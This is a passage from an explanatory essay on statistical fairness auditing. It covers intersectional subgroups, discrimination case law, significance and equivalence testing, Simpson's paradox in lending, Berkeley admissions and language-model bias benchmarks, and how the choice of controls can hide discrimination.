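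If the employer reports a single figure for "minority applicants", the selection rate for that group is 96% of the white rate, which passes both the four-fifths rule and the stricter 90% threshold. But black applicants are selected at 60% of the white rate and half the Asian rate. The merged figure looks good because it is an average weighted by group size, and the high rate for Asian applicants offsets the low rate for black applicants. If there had been 400 Asian applicants, selected at the same rate, the merged rate would have equalled the white rate.

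The employer could instead drop the few black applicants from the report, since some audit rules allow very small groups to be left out. Only Asian and white applicants would remain, and the report would show a minority group doing better than the majority. Pooling can even reverse a gap, an effect called Simpson's paradox.

Parity among narrow groups, by contrast, guarantees parity among the broad groups made up of them. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) shows this for differential fairness, a measure based on the ratio between any two groups' rates. The ratio must lie between e^−ε and e^ε, so ε = 0 means perfect equality. If every combination of traits, such as race with sex, meets the standard for a given ε, each trait on its own does too, because a broad group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates and can't lie outside their range.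 In the employer's case, the smallest ε that meets the standard is 0.69 for the three separate groups but only 0.04 for the merged comparison. An auditor who can make only one comparison should therefore use the narrowest groups for which there is enough data.

### Black women as a group in law

American courts faced this problem long before machine learning. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal judgment in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), General Motors cut the workforce at its St. Louis plant from 8,561 to 6,378 in 1974, dismissing the most recently hired workers first. Before 1970 the plant had employed one black woman, a janitor. By late 1973 it employed 155 black women among about 8,500 workers, and nearly all of these women had been hired that year. The layoffs removed every black woman except the janitor.

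Five of the women sued on behalf of black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that they could allege "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex discrimination claim partly because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 came into force. The legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) points out in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that those women were white. The court proposed that the women who sued join another race discrimination case against the company, and dismissed their race claim without deciding it. The court's test was weaker than statistical parity, because an employer could pass the sex half by hiring some white women, even at a lower rate than men.

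The court also feared that such claims would lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", a passage Crenshaw quotes. That is a real difficulty, but it is not a good reason to ignore a group as large and obvious as black women. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit said it did "not subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. It still rejected the women's challenge to the layoffs, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that neutral seniority systems were lawful even if they carried earlier discrimination forward. Crenshaw notes that other courts later accepted that the Civil Rights Act protects black women as such.

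The women in *DeGraffenreid* lost partly because the court's groups were too broad to show the harm. Winning recognition as a separate group can create a new problem, because the group may be too small to prove discrimination. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), which Crenshaw also discusses, a black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. From 1976 to 1979, white men held between 70% and 77% of first-level supervisory jobs at the company and black women between 0% and 2.2%. Because Moore had complained of discrimination as a black woman, the court would not let her represent all women, so she couldn't use the statistics for women as a whole. The court then narrowed the comparison to black women qualified for the jobs, and said that promoting two more would have brought black women to their expected share of supervisors. Moore lost because the court did not accept so small a shortfall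 as evidence of discrimination.

### Searching for unfair subgroups

Kearns and colleagues propose requiring fairness across a very large collection of subgroups instead of a few groups named in advance. The collection can't include every possible subgroup, because any imperfect model treats the people it gets wrong terribly, and an auditor could always define them as a group after seeing the results. The researchers therefore limit the search to groups that a simple rule over protected attributes can describe. The rule can be a combination of traits, such as "black and female and over 40", or a linear threshold, which gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose weighted total exceeds a cutoff.

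To measure unfairness, they multiply two numbers. For statistical parity, these are:

- the subgroup's share of the population
- the gap between the subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate

A model passes if the product is at most a tolerance γ for every subgroup in the collection. In the opening example, black women are a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The method is the same for false positive rates, except that the share counts only people in the subgroup who don't have the outcome.

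The number of subgroups grows so fast that checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair subgroup is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm looks for a rule that predicts a label from data. "Agnostic" means that none of the available rules has to be perfect, and "weak" means that the algorithm only has to do somewhat better than guessing whenever a reasonably good rule exists.

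The two problems are linked because if a model treats a subgroup differently, membership of that subgroup helps predict the model's decisions. Suppose a model accepts 50% of all applicants but only 30% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of them. It must accept 55% of everyone else. Someone who guesses "rejected" for each member of the subgroup and "accepted" for all others will be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Conversely, if a rule over protected attributes predicts a model's decisions better than chance, the people the rule picks out, or those it leaves out, fare differently from the average.

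Because of this equivalence, standard assumptions in complexity theory imply that no algorithm can audit efficiently in every case, even for simple combinations of yes/no traits. But programmers routinely get good results on learning problems that are hard in the worst case. An auditor can train an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the model's decisions from people's protected attributes, then examine any rule that predicts them well. Finding such a rule is evidence of unfairness, but failing to find one is weaker evidence of fairness, because the algorithm may have missed a rule that exists.

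The same idea can help build a fairer model. Kearns and colleagues treat training as a game between two programs, a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Learner chooses a classifier, and the Auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst violation across the classifiers chosen so far. If that violation exceeds the tolerance, the Learner has to balance a penalty for it against prediction errors in the next round. The final model picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. Kearns and colleagues proved that, if both programs can solve their learning problems, one version of this procedure takes a reasonable number of steps to get close to the most accurate model that stays within the tolerance. In experiments, they used a simpler version with weaker guarantees, and linear regression instead of a perfect solver for the learning problems.

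They tested it on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 American communities, by predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Learner could use 122 features, and the Auditor could define subgroups by any linear threshold over 18 protected attributes, mostly related to race. These included each racial group's share of the population, its average income and its share of the police force. Predicting "low crime" everywhere would be wrong 30% of the time. The experiment produced a range of compromises, from an error rate of about 21% with no measured unfairness to about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025. An unfairness of 0.025 could arise if the low-crime communities in some subgroup made up 10% of the data and had a false positive rate 25 points away from the overall rate.

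The results show that a model can satisfy this demanding standard and still make useful predictions, though in this case it made nine more errors per 100 communities. But the figures come from the programs' training data, and "no measured unfairness" means only that an imperfect Auditor found none.

Multiplying a subgroup's disparity by its share of the population creates a loophole, which Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. If the tolerance is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has essentially no protection. The model could be wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else, and the product would still be below 0.01.

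A developer could exploit this by collecting less data on a group. Himmelreich and colleagues consider a model that is right 85% of the time overall and 15% of the time for one group. If that group makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes with a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, the score rises to 0.14 and the model fails, even if neither accuracy has changed. The extra data might well have helped the developer improve the model. Kearns and colleagues had a good reason to weight by group size, since nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. But their score counts a group too small to measure as fairly treated, when it should count as unmeasured.

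Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently developed a similar approach, called multicalibration, for models that produce scores. As Kearns and colleagues describe it, multicalibration requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection. A lender with a multicalibrated score could not overstate the risk of black women and understate that of black men so that the errors cancelled out in the average for black applicants. The lender could still approve the groups at very different rates, because calibration does not require equal approval rates.

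### Combining many gaps into one number

An audit of many subgroups produces many gaps, which someone usually has to summarise. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) calls the summary formula a meta-metric and shows that different meta-metrics can lead to conflicting assessments. The employer's three groups are enough to produce such a conflict. Suppose the current model selects 50% of white, 60% of Asian and 30% of black applicants, and an alternative would select 60% of white, 40% of Asian and 40% of black applicants.

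| Summary, in percentage points | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between any two groups | 30 | 20 |
| Average distance from the overall rate, weighted by group size | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| Largest product of group share and distance from the overall rate | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The alternative model is fairer when measured by the largest gap, but less fair by the other two summaries, which give more weight to the 1,000 white applicants. Kearns and colleagues use the third summary. An analyst could defend any of the three, and could also choose one after seeing which model came out fairer under each.

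Monnier and colleagues argue that auditors should explicitly justify the formula and match it to their idea of fairness. The largest gap is the natural choice if the concern is that no group should fare much worse than another. A weighted average measures how far the typical person's group is from the overall rate. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one measure of overall disparity and another of the worst gap between groups. Reporting both is a sensible precaution, but a table of the rates for each group is better because readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer.

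### Gaps that arise by chance

Dividing people more finely exposes hidden gaps, but it also creates gaps that mean nothing, like those in Meding and Hagendorff's simulation with random attributes. Auditors judge whether a gap is larger than chance would easily produce by calculating a confidence interval, a range of values for the true gap that are reasonably compatible with the data. For two groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the usual 95% interval is:

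(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Each fraction under the square root is the variance of one group's rate, which measures how much the rate would vary from sample to sample. The formula adds the variances even though it subtracts the rates, because an error in either rate makes the gap less certain. For the employer's white and black applicants, the gap is 20 points and the interval runs from 12.9 to 27.1. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant. When the employer merges the Asian and black applicants, the gap falls to two points and the interval runs from −3.4 to 7.4. This interval includes zero, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

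Adding the variances is correct only if the two estimates are independent, and auditors who forget this can miss discrimination. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined a test of whether an insurer's pricing factor works as a stand-in for race. The auditor fits two statistical models to the insurer's prices, one that includes race and one that doesn't, and measures how much the factor's effect changes. Both models use the same prices, so their errors partly cancel out, and adding the variances overstates the uncertainty. With the standard formula, the test flagged none of the 34 Illinois car insurers whose quotes they analyzed. With their corrected formula, it found a significant change for all 34, and for 16 the change also exceeded their threshold for being large enough to matter. They present this as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any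 insurer, because the data described zip codes and they had to estimate race.

The more attributes an auditor tests, the more of these chance gaps will look significant. Meding and Hagendorff examined 134 yes/no attributes in the medical spending survey. With a 5% threshold, testing a model that was fair on all of them would produce about seven false alarms on average. A critic could make the fair model look unfair by publishing one of these false alarms and omitting the other tests, which is a form of intra-metric hacking.

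For 134 attributes, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.04%. The multiplier in the formula rises from 1.96 to about 3.56, and every interval becomes 1.8 times as wide. To get the original precision back, an auditor would need more than three times as much data. Besides the gap in true positive rates between black and white patients, Meding and Hagendorff corrected two other racial gaps:

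| Metric | Gap in points | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Error rate | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Statistical parity | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

Without the correction, all three gaps were significant. With it, only the gap in statistical parity was.

The corrected results depend on how many other attributes the analyst tested, which has nothing to do with how the model treats black patients. The gap in equal opportunity would have stopped being significant if the analyst had corrected for one attribute besides race. The gap in error rates would have stayed significant after a correction for 50 attributes, but not for 134. A company could therefore hide a racial gap by testing many attributes that nobody expects to matter, applying the correction, and presenting the audit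 as rigorous.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend that analysts choose which attributes to examine before looking at the data and label any wider search as exploratory. This addresses both padding and cherry-picking. Race is an obvious attribute to check in a model of health care use, and an analyst who had planned only that test would have no reason to correct for 133 others. An analyst who tested all 134 and picked race because it stood out would need the correction.

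### Why "not significant" does not mean fair

Significance tests and the Bonferroni correction guard against accusing a fair model, but an audit can also go wrong by clearing an unfair one.

Suppose an auditor has data on 100 people in each of two groups, and the model selects 50% of one and 40% of the other. The variances of these rates are 0.0025 and 0.0024, and the square root of their sum is 0.07, so the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from −3.7 to 23.7 points. Because the interval includes zero, a company could truthfully report that the auditor had found no statistically significant disparity. But the data are also compatible with a true gap of more than 20 points, so they are much too weak to support a claim that the model treats the groups alike.

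If the true rates are 50% and 40%, a sample of this size will give a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time, and the model will pass the other 70%. If the auditor tests ten attributes and applies the Bonferroni correction, the chance of detecting this gap falls to about 8%. A company that wants to pass therefore has good reason to prefer small samples, many attributes and strict corrections, each of which can look like ordinary caution or thrift.

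When a group is very small, a test may find no significant disadvantage even if a model rejects every member. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates what share of a group a model must reject, given the group's size and the overall rejection rate, before a test can conclude that the group is at a disadvantage. In a simple version of the calculation, if a model rejects 80% of all applicants, the probability that it rejects all 13 members of a group by chance is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. An auditor with a 5% threshold would therefore find no significant disadvantage.

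The choice of test also affects whether an audit finds a problem. *FairTree* (2026) compares two ways of finding subgroups for which a model performs worse, using simulated data where the correct answer is known. When the differences between groups were moderate, a permutation test, which compares the real gap with gaps in randomly shuffled data, almost never detected the problem. A fluctuation test often did, and it still worked well when the minority group made up only 20% of a sample of 500. A report that the permutation test had found nothing would therefore have been very weak evidence that the model was fair. Readers of an audit need to know the test's power, which is the probability that it would find a gap of the size they care about.

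### Making the firm show that the gap is small

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the firm instead of the regulator, which is why Huang and Hooker propose using it for fairness. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap. The test assumes that the true gap is at least that large, and the firm passes only if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption. According to Huang and Hooker, the method comes from drug regulation, where a company has to show that two products have nearly the same effect and can't simply report that it found no difference.

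The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each direction of the gap. With a 5% threshold, this is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The table shows the results of both kinds of test on three samples, with a margin of five points in either direction.

| People in each group | Selection rates | Significance test | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Can the firm show that the gap is under five points? |
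|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 40% | Not significant | −1.5 to 21.5 | No, and the gap could be zero or very large |
| 1,000 | 50% and 40% | Significant | 6.4 to 13.6 | No, the gap is probably above five points |
| 5,000 | 50% and 48% | Significant | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes |

The significance test clears only the first model, which has the least evidence, and flags the third, whose gap is almost certainly small. The equivalence test clears only the third. Huang and Hooker's audit procedure has three possible verdicts: Insufficient Information, which corresponds to the first row, Fail, to the middle row, and Pass, to the last. The Insufficient Information verdict is valuable because it prevents a firm from presenting a lack of data as a finding of fairness.

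Some companies already accept this argument. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how a company evaluated software that helps decide whether a health insurer should approve a treatment in advance. The company uses significance tests only as an initial screen, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that groups are similar. Its main assessment compares confidence intervals with a tolerance band set beforehand.

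Setting a tolerance does not in itself put the burden of proof on the firm. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes between certifying a violation and screening for one. Its certification method prioritizes avoiding false findings against firms whose gap is within the tolerance, while its screening method puts more weight on detecting gaps that slightly exceed it. Certification is the right approach for a regulator about to impose a fine. But failing to certify a violation is no more proof of fairness than failing to find a significant difference, even if the report mentions a tolerance.

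Himmelreich and colleagues describe the two starting points as those of an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes that it is unfair. They apply both to a standard that the model's accuracy for every group should exceed some minimum. With a minimum of 70% and a group of 50 people, their formulas imply that the optimist would accept a model that was right about only 30 of them, while the pessimist would require at least 40. This gap narrows as the sample grows. A firm facing the pessimist therefore has a reason to collect more data, while a firm facing the optimist may benefit from collecting less.

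The main objection to the pessimist's approach is that a fair model can fail for lack of data. With 100 people in each group and a margin of ten points, a firm could not pass even if its model selected exactly half of each group. To pass, it would need at least 136 people per group, or 542 for a margin of five points. A large bank could find enough people to compare men and women, but not to compare every combination of traits. Himmelreich and colleagues estimate that a European audit might have to consider 2,592 subgroups, based on a modest list of attributes. With 542 people in each, the audit would need about 1.4 million people. For most of these subgroups, the auditor will have to conclude that there is not enough information.

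It seems fair to ask a critic who says a model discriminates to show that the gap is unlikely to be chance, and to ask a company that advertises its model as fair to show that any gap is small. Equivalence tests require the company to do this. They also remove the benefit of padding an audit with irrelevant attributes, because a company that must pass every comparison gains nothing by adding more. But the company can still drop the group with the largest gap, merge it with another, or choose the margin after seeing the results. With a margin of 25 points, even the sample of 100 people per group would pass.

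## Averages that hide discrimination, and controls that explain it away

After choosing the metric and the protected groups, an auditor still has to decide whether to compare the groups across the whole business or separately within each branch, department or type of case. This choice can reverse the result. Suppose a lender has two branches, and 1,000 people from each of groups A and B apply for loans.

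| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Branch X | 360 of 400 (90%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Branch Y | 240 of 600 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Both branches | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The lender can truthfully report perfect statistical parity, but each branch approves group A at a rate ten percentage points higher than group B. A group's overall approval rate is an average of its rates at the two branches, weighted by how many of its members apply to each. Group B does worse at both branches, but more of its members apply to branch X, which approves most people, and this exactly offsets the disadvantage.

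If 700 members of group B used branch X instead of 600, the group's overall approval rate would be 65%. The lender would then seem to favour group B by five points, while each branch still favoured group A by ten. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, can happen only if the groups use the branches in different proportions and the branches have different approval rates. A larger sample would show the same reversal, because it isn't caused by chance.

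In this example, the branch figures better show how the lender treats people. But splitting the data can also hide discrimination. Suppose the branches treat the two groups alike, with X approving 85% of applicants and Y 35%, but the lender's website sends 800 members of group A and 200 of group B to branch X. The lender then approves 75% of group A and 45% of group B. A report that compared the groups within each branch would show no gap, because the unfair treatment happened before anyone reached a branch.

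### Pooled scores for language models

An average over different kinds of test question can hide a problem, much as an average over branches can. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to avoid gender bias and checked how this affected bias related to other attributes, such as race, disability and physical appearance. They used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions are ambiguous. In one, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good teacher. The text gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is "not answerable". The other half include evidence, such as bad reviews of one teacher, so the correct answer is one of the people described.

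The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred answer in each pair of answers more likely. After training on gender questions, all three models were more accurate on every attribute when the researchers pooled the two kinds of question. For physical appearance, however, the pooled improvement hid a drop in accuracy on one kind of question. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

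| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough evidence | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability, although its pooled accuracy rose for both. A developer who published only the pooled scores could truthfully claim an improvement on every attribute.

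Paraschou and colleagues relate their findings to Simpson's paradox, but the pattern is not a full reversal like the one at the lender's branches. Accuracy rose on one kind of question and fell on the other, and the average concealed the fall. The pooled gain depends on the benchmark having equal numbers of each kind. If more than about 59% of the questions on physical appearance had been ambiguous, Llama's pooled accuracy would have fallen.

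The drop in scores on physical appearance was statistically significant in all three models, but it was not visible in the pooled scores. It does not show that the models became more prejudiced about appearance, because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question means that the model named somebody without evidence, not necessarily the person the stereotype suggests. The researchers also trained and tested the models on the same benchmark, and they acknowledge that it is hard to separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the question format.

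### Berkeley's graduate admissions

The best-known real example of Simpson's paradox comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For the fall of 1973, its graduate departments admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) calculated that 277 more women would have been admitted if admission had been unrelated to sex. A shortfall that large was very unlikely to be due to chance.

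The departments made the admission decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments where a comparison was possible, four had a statistically significant bias against women and together admitted 26 too few. Six had a significant bias against men and admitted 64 too few. Bias in particular departments therefore did not explain most of the shortfall of 277 women.

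The explanation was that men and women had applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. The departments that attracted many women tended to reject a larger share of applicants of both sexes. When the researchers compared women with men in the same department and added up the results, they found that Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than expected.

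*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, which together received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
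| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

The overall admission rate was 15 points higher for men than for women. To adjust for choice of department, Freedman and colleagues averaged the departmental rates again, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women combined. The adjusted rates were 39% for men and 43% for women.

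That four-point advantage for women depends on how the departments are weighted. It grows to about seven points if each department is weighted by the number of men who applied, and disappears if the weights are the numbers of women. The difference arises because women did much better than men in department A, where many men applied but few women did. An analyst could therefore report an advantage of seven points, four points or none, and describe each figure as adjusted for department.

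Bickel and colleagues concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against female applicants. They warned that regulators who relied on the pooled figures might have felt justified in withholding research funds from the university. Later summaries often leave out two of their caveats. They assumed, without testing it, that the men and women applying to a given field were equally well qualified. They also pointed out that bias against women in one department could cancel out bias against men in another, so a campus total near zero would not show that every department was fair.

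The researchers' most important caution was about how women came to choose their departments. Fewer women had the mathematical preparation that many fields required, and those fields were generally easier to get into. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded, and that often offered worse job prospects. The admissions figures could not show whether that earlier sorting was fair.

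*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) nevertheless summarises Berkeley as a case of no discrimination, which goes too far. The evidence largely clears the admissions committees, but it doesn't clear the schools that prepared the applicants, or show whether the university was right to have so few places in the fields that women chose. Buyl and De Bie, who also discuss Berkeley, conclude more carefully that the level of aggregation can change the result, without claiming that one level is always better.

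### Splitting a gap into two parts

Comparing men and women within each department is an informal test of conditional statistical parity. This criterion requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on some factor that the analyst considers a legitimate reason for treating people differently. If E is that factor, then for every value e and for groups A and B:

P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, G = B)

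For example, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that detains black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. The rule could still detain far more black defendants overall if they had more convictions on average.

Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, present methods for measuring how much of a gap between groups is explained by factors such as education, and for removing only the unexplained part. They argue that forcing equal rates can itself be unfair. For instance, if more men than women have the education a job needs, an employer who hired both at the same rate would be discriminating against men.

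Žliobaitė and colleagues show how the calculation works with an invented university that has two programmes.

| | Medicine | Computer science | Both programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women admitted | 120 of 800 (15%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 19% |
| Men admitted | 50 of 200 (25%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 41% |

The overall gap is 22 points. To find how much of it the choice of programme explains, they first estimate the rate at which each programme would have admitted everyone if it had treated the sexes alike. They use the midpoint between the two actual rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. For each programme, they then multiply this rate by the difference between the share of men and the share of women who applied there, and add up the results:

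explained gap = (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = 12 points

They call the remaining ten points "bad" discrimination. For the lender whose two branches each favoured group A, the same formula gives an explained gap of −10 points and an unexplained gap of +10, so it detects the disparity that the lender's equal overall rates hide.

The size of the explained part depends on which admission rates the analyst treats as fair. An analyst might instead use each programme's actual overall rate, which is 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. The explained part of the gap would then rise to 15.6 points and the "bad" part would fall to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because discrimination has lowered medicine's overall rate. Most of its applicants are women, and it admits them at a lower rate than men. Using that rate would count some of the discrimination as an explanation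 for the gap.

European legal scholars have proposed a similar measure, conditional demographic disparity. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) explains that the measure compares a disadvantaged group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people refused, among people who are alike on the chosen factor. In the table that opened this section, group B makes up 57% of the people branch X approved and 75% of those it refused, a gap of 18 points. The gap in approval rates at the same branch is ten points. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know which measure produced each one.

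### Controls that discrimination helped to produce

All these calculations assume that the factor, called a control variable or control, is a legitimate reason for the gap. If discrimination affected the control itself, adjusting for it will hide some of that discrimination.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 men and 1,000 women who do their jobs equally well. Managers have put 600 of the men but only 400 of the women in the senior grade. A model then decides who gets a bonus.

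| | Senior grade | Junior grade | Both grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who get a bonus | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Women who get a bonus | 45% | 15% | 27% |

The bonus gap between men and women is 11 points overall and five points within each grade. The employer could report that job grade explains six of the 11 points and that only five remain. The arithmetic is correct, but the men and women perform equally well, so the employer had no good reason to promote more of the men. The six "explained" points are the effect of unfair promotions on bonuses.

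Postcodes raise the same difficulty in lending. Žliobaitė and colleagues note that a postcode can provide useful information about property prices but can also stand in for race. Refusing loans by neighbourhood in this way is called redlining. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from the areas where most of group B lives and approves everyone else. The lender treats the two groups identically within each postcode, so it satisfies conditional statistical parity if and only if the analyst controls for postcode.

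The same trick works for any model that does not use the protected attribute. People with identical inputs get the same decision, or the same chance of it, so an analyst who controls for every input will never find a gap. This is worthless as evidence because it would be true of a fair model and an unfair one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss a related idea, "fairness through blindness", which means withholding attributes such as race to try to make a model fair. They note that it is hard to find "legitimate" inputs that have no correlation with race, and that blindness does not necessarily reduce racial disparities. They think conditional parity mitigates these limitations, but it can't if the analyst controls for every input, because any blind model will then pass.

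Adding controls also leaves fewer people to compare. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives an example with 12 job applicants that controls for education and experience. Four applicants match no one of the other sex on both, so they drop out of the comparison. With real data, an analyst could keep adding controls until the groups were so small that no gap was statistically significant.

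*Machine learning fairness notions* warns that conditional parity gives a decision maker "a tool to game the system" and recommends that domain experts or legal officers choose which factors to control for. Kamiran and Žliobaitė likewise leave the choice to the law or to domain experts, and *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* reports a proposal to have courts decide case by case. These arrangements would stop a company from trying many sets of controls and keeping the most flattering one.

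But an outsider can't work from a list of acceptable factors, because the same factor may be legitimate at one company and not at another. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) treats working hours as a possible explanation for differences in monthly pay between men and women, but not whether someone is a husband or a wife. Working hours are a good reason to pay people different amounts if employees choose their own hours, but a poor one if the employer offers full-time posts mainly to men. The survey also labels whatever remains after subtracting the explained part of a gap "illegal discrimination", but the subtraction can't establish that.

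Leaving out all controls would not solve the problem. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two errors. Omitted-variable bias arises when an analyst fails to control for something relevant. For example, a critic who ignored applicants' debts might blame a lender for a gap caused by differences in ability to repay. Included-variable bias arises when an analyst controls for something irrelevant, such as a postcode that doesn't help to predict repayment.

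Their remedy, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps. For a lender, the analyst would:

1. use all the available information to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying
2. compare approval rates among people with the same estimated chance, with no other controls
3. calculate how much the result could change if the data lacked some important factor.

A postcode then counts only as far as it helps predict repayment. If the redlining lender refused applicants in group B who were as likely to repay as those it approved in group A, this comparison would reveal the gap.

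The method is clearly better than letting the company choose its own controls, but it needs an objective that the analyst can measure. Repayment is a reasonable objective for a lender, though lenders see it only for the people they approve. An objective for bonuses is harder to find. If the employer's only measure of performance is a rating by the managers who made the unfair promotions, the adjustment may carry their bias into the result. The estimate must also use all relevant information, because even a calibrated score can leave out details that would identify good borrowers in one group.

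### What a causal diagram can settle

A causal diagram helps an analyst decide what to control for. Its arrows show which variables directly influence which others. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) defines a causal path as a route that follows the direction of the arrows, such as sex → job grade → bonus.

The diagram shows whether a variable is a common cause or a step on the path from the protected attribute to the decision. Suppose a lender approves fewer members of one religion than of another. The region where people grew up may influence both their religion and, through local wages, their chance of getting a loan. Region is then a common cause, and analysts who ignored it would blame the lender for regional differences in wages. Blau, Fariha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* that analysts must account for common causes when they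 estimate the effect of one variable on another.

An employee's sex influences their job grade, which in turn influences their bonus, so controlling for grade removes this indirect effect. The remaining five points measure how differently the bonus model treats men and women in the same grade. The full 11 points also include the effect of the promotions. An auditor checking only the model might reasonably report the five points, but an employer that wants to claim it pays bonuses fairly needs to account for all 11.

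At Berkeley, sex could influence admission either directly or through the choice of department. Comparing applicants within departments isolates the direct influence only if nothing else affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Academic ability might well affect both. If only unusually strong women applied to the most competitive departments, equal admission rates there would conceal discrimination against them. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the assumption by Bickel and colleagues that the men and women in each field were equally qualified.

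Even a correct diagram doesn't show whether a path is fair. The path from group to branch to loan approval looks the same whether applicants choose the nearest branch or the lender's website sends group B to the branch that refuses most people. Adding the website to the diagram would make the second case easy to judge, but other cases would remain difficult. For instance, group B might live further from branch X because of housing discrimination decades ago, and people could disagree about whether the lender should do anything about it. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) lists what counts as an objective justification among the points society still has to settle.

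The diagram can also be wrong. Blau and colleagues take theirs as given, and say that experts can draw one or an algorithm can infer one from data. Regoli and colleagues list assumptions about causal structure and the use of human attributes as causes among the unresolved problems. An employer who draws no arrow from sex to job grade assumes that promotions were fair, and every later calculation relies on that assumption. Readers can challenge it more easily if the employer publishes the diagram and reports the gap with and without the disputed control.

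## Choosing the test data, the model run or the benchmark

After a lender has chosen a metric, the groups to compare and the controls, it still has to choose which people to test and which version of its model to use. Suppose it reports a gap of two points between groups. It may have tested one model in 28 ways and published the lowest result, in which case a reader needs to see the other results. It may have trained ten models and kept the one with the smallest gap, in which case the reader needs a fresh test of that model. Or it may have measured the gap correctly, but in a test too narrow to support its claims about its lending, and then neither the other results nor a fresh test of the same kind will help.

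### One model, 28 evaluations

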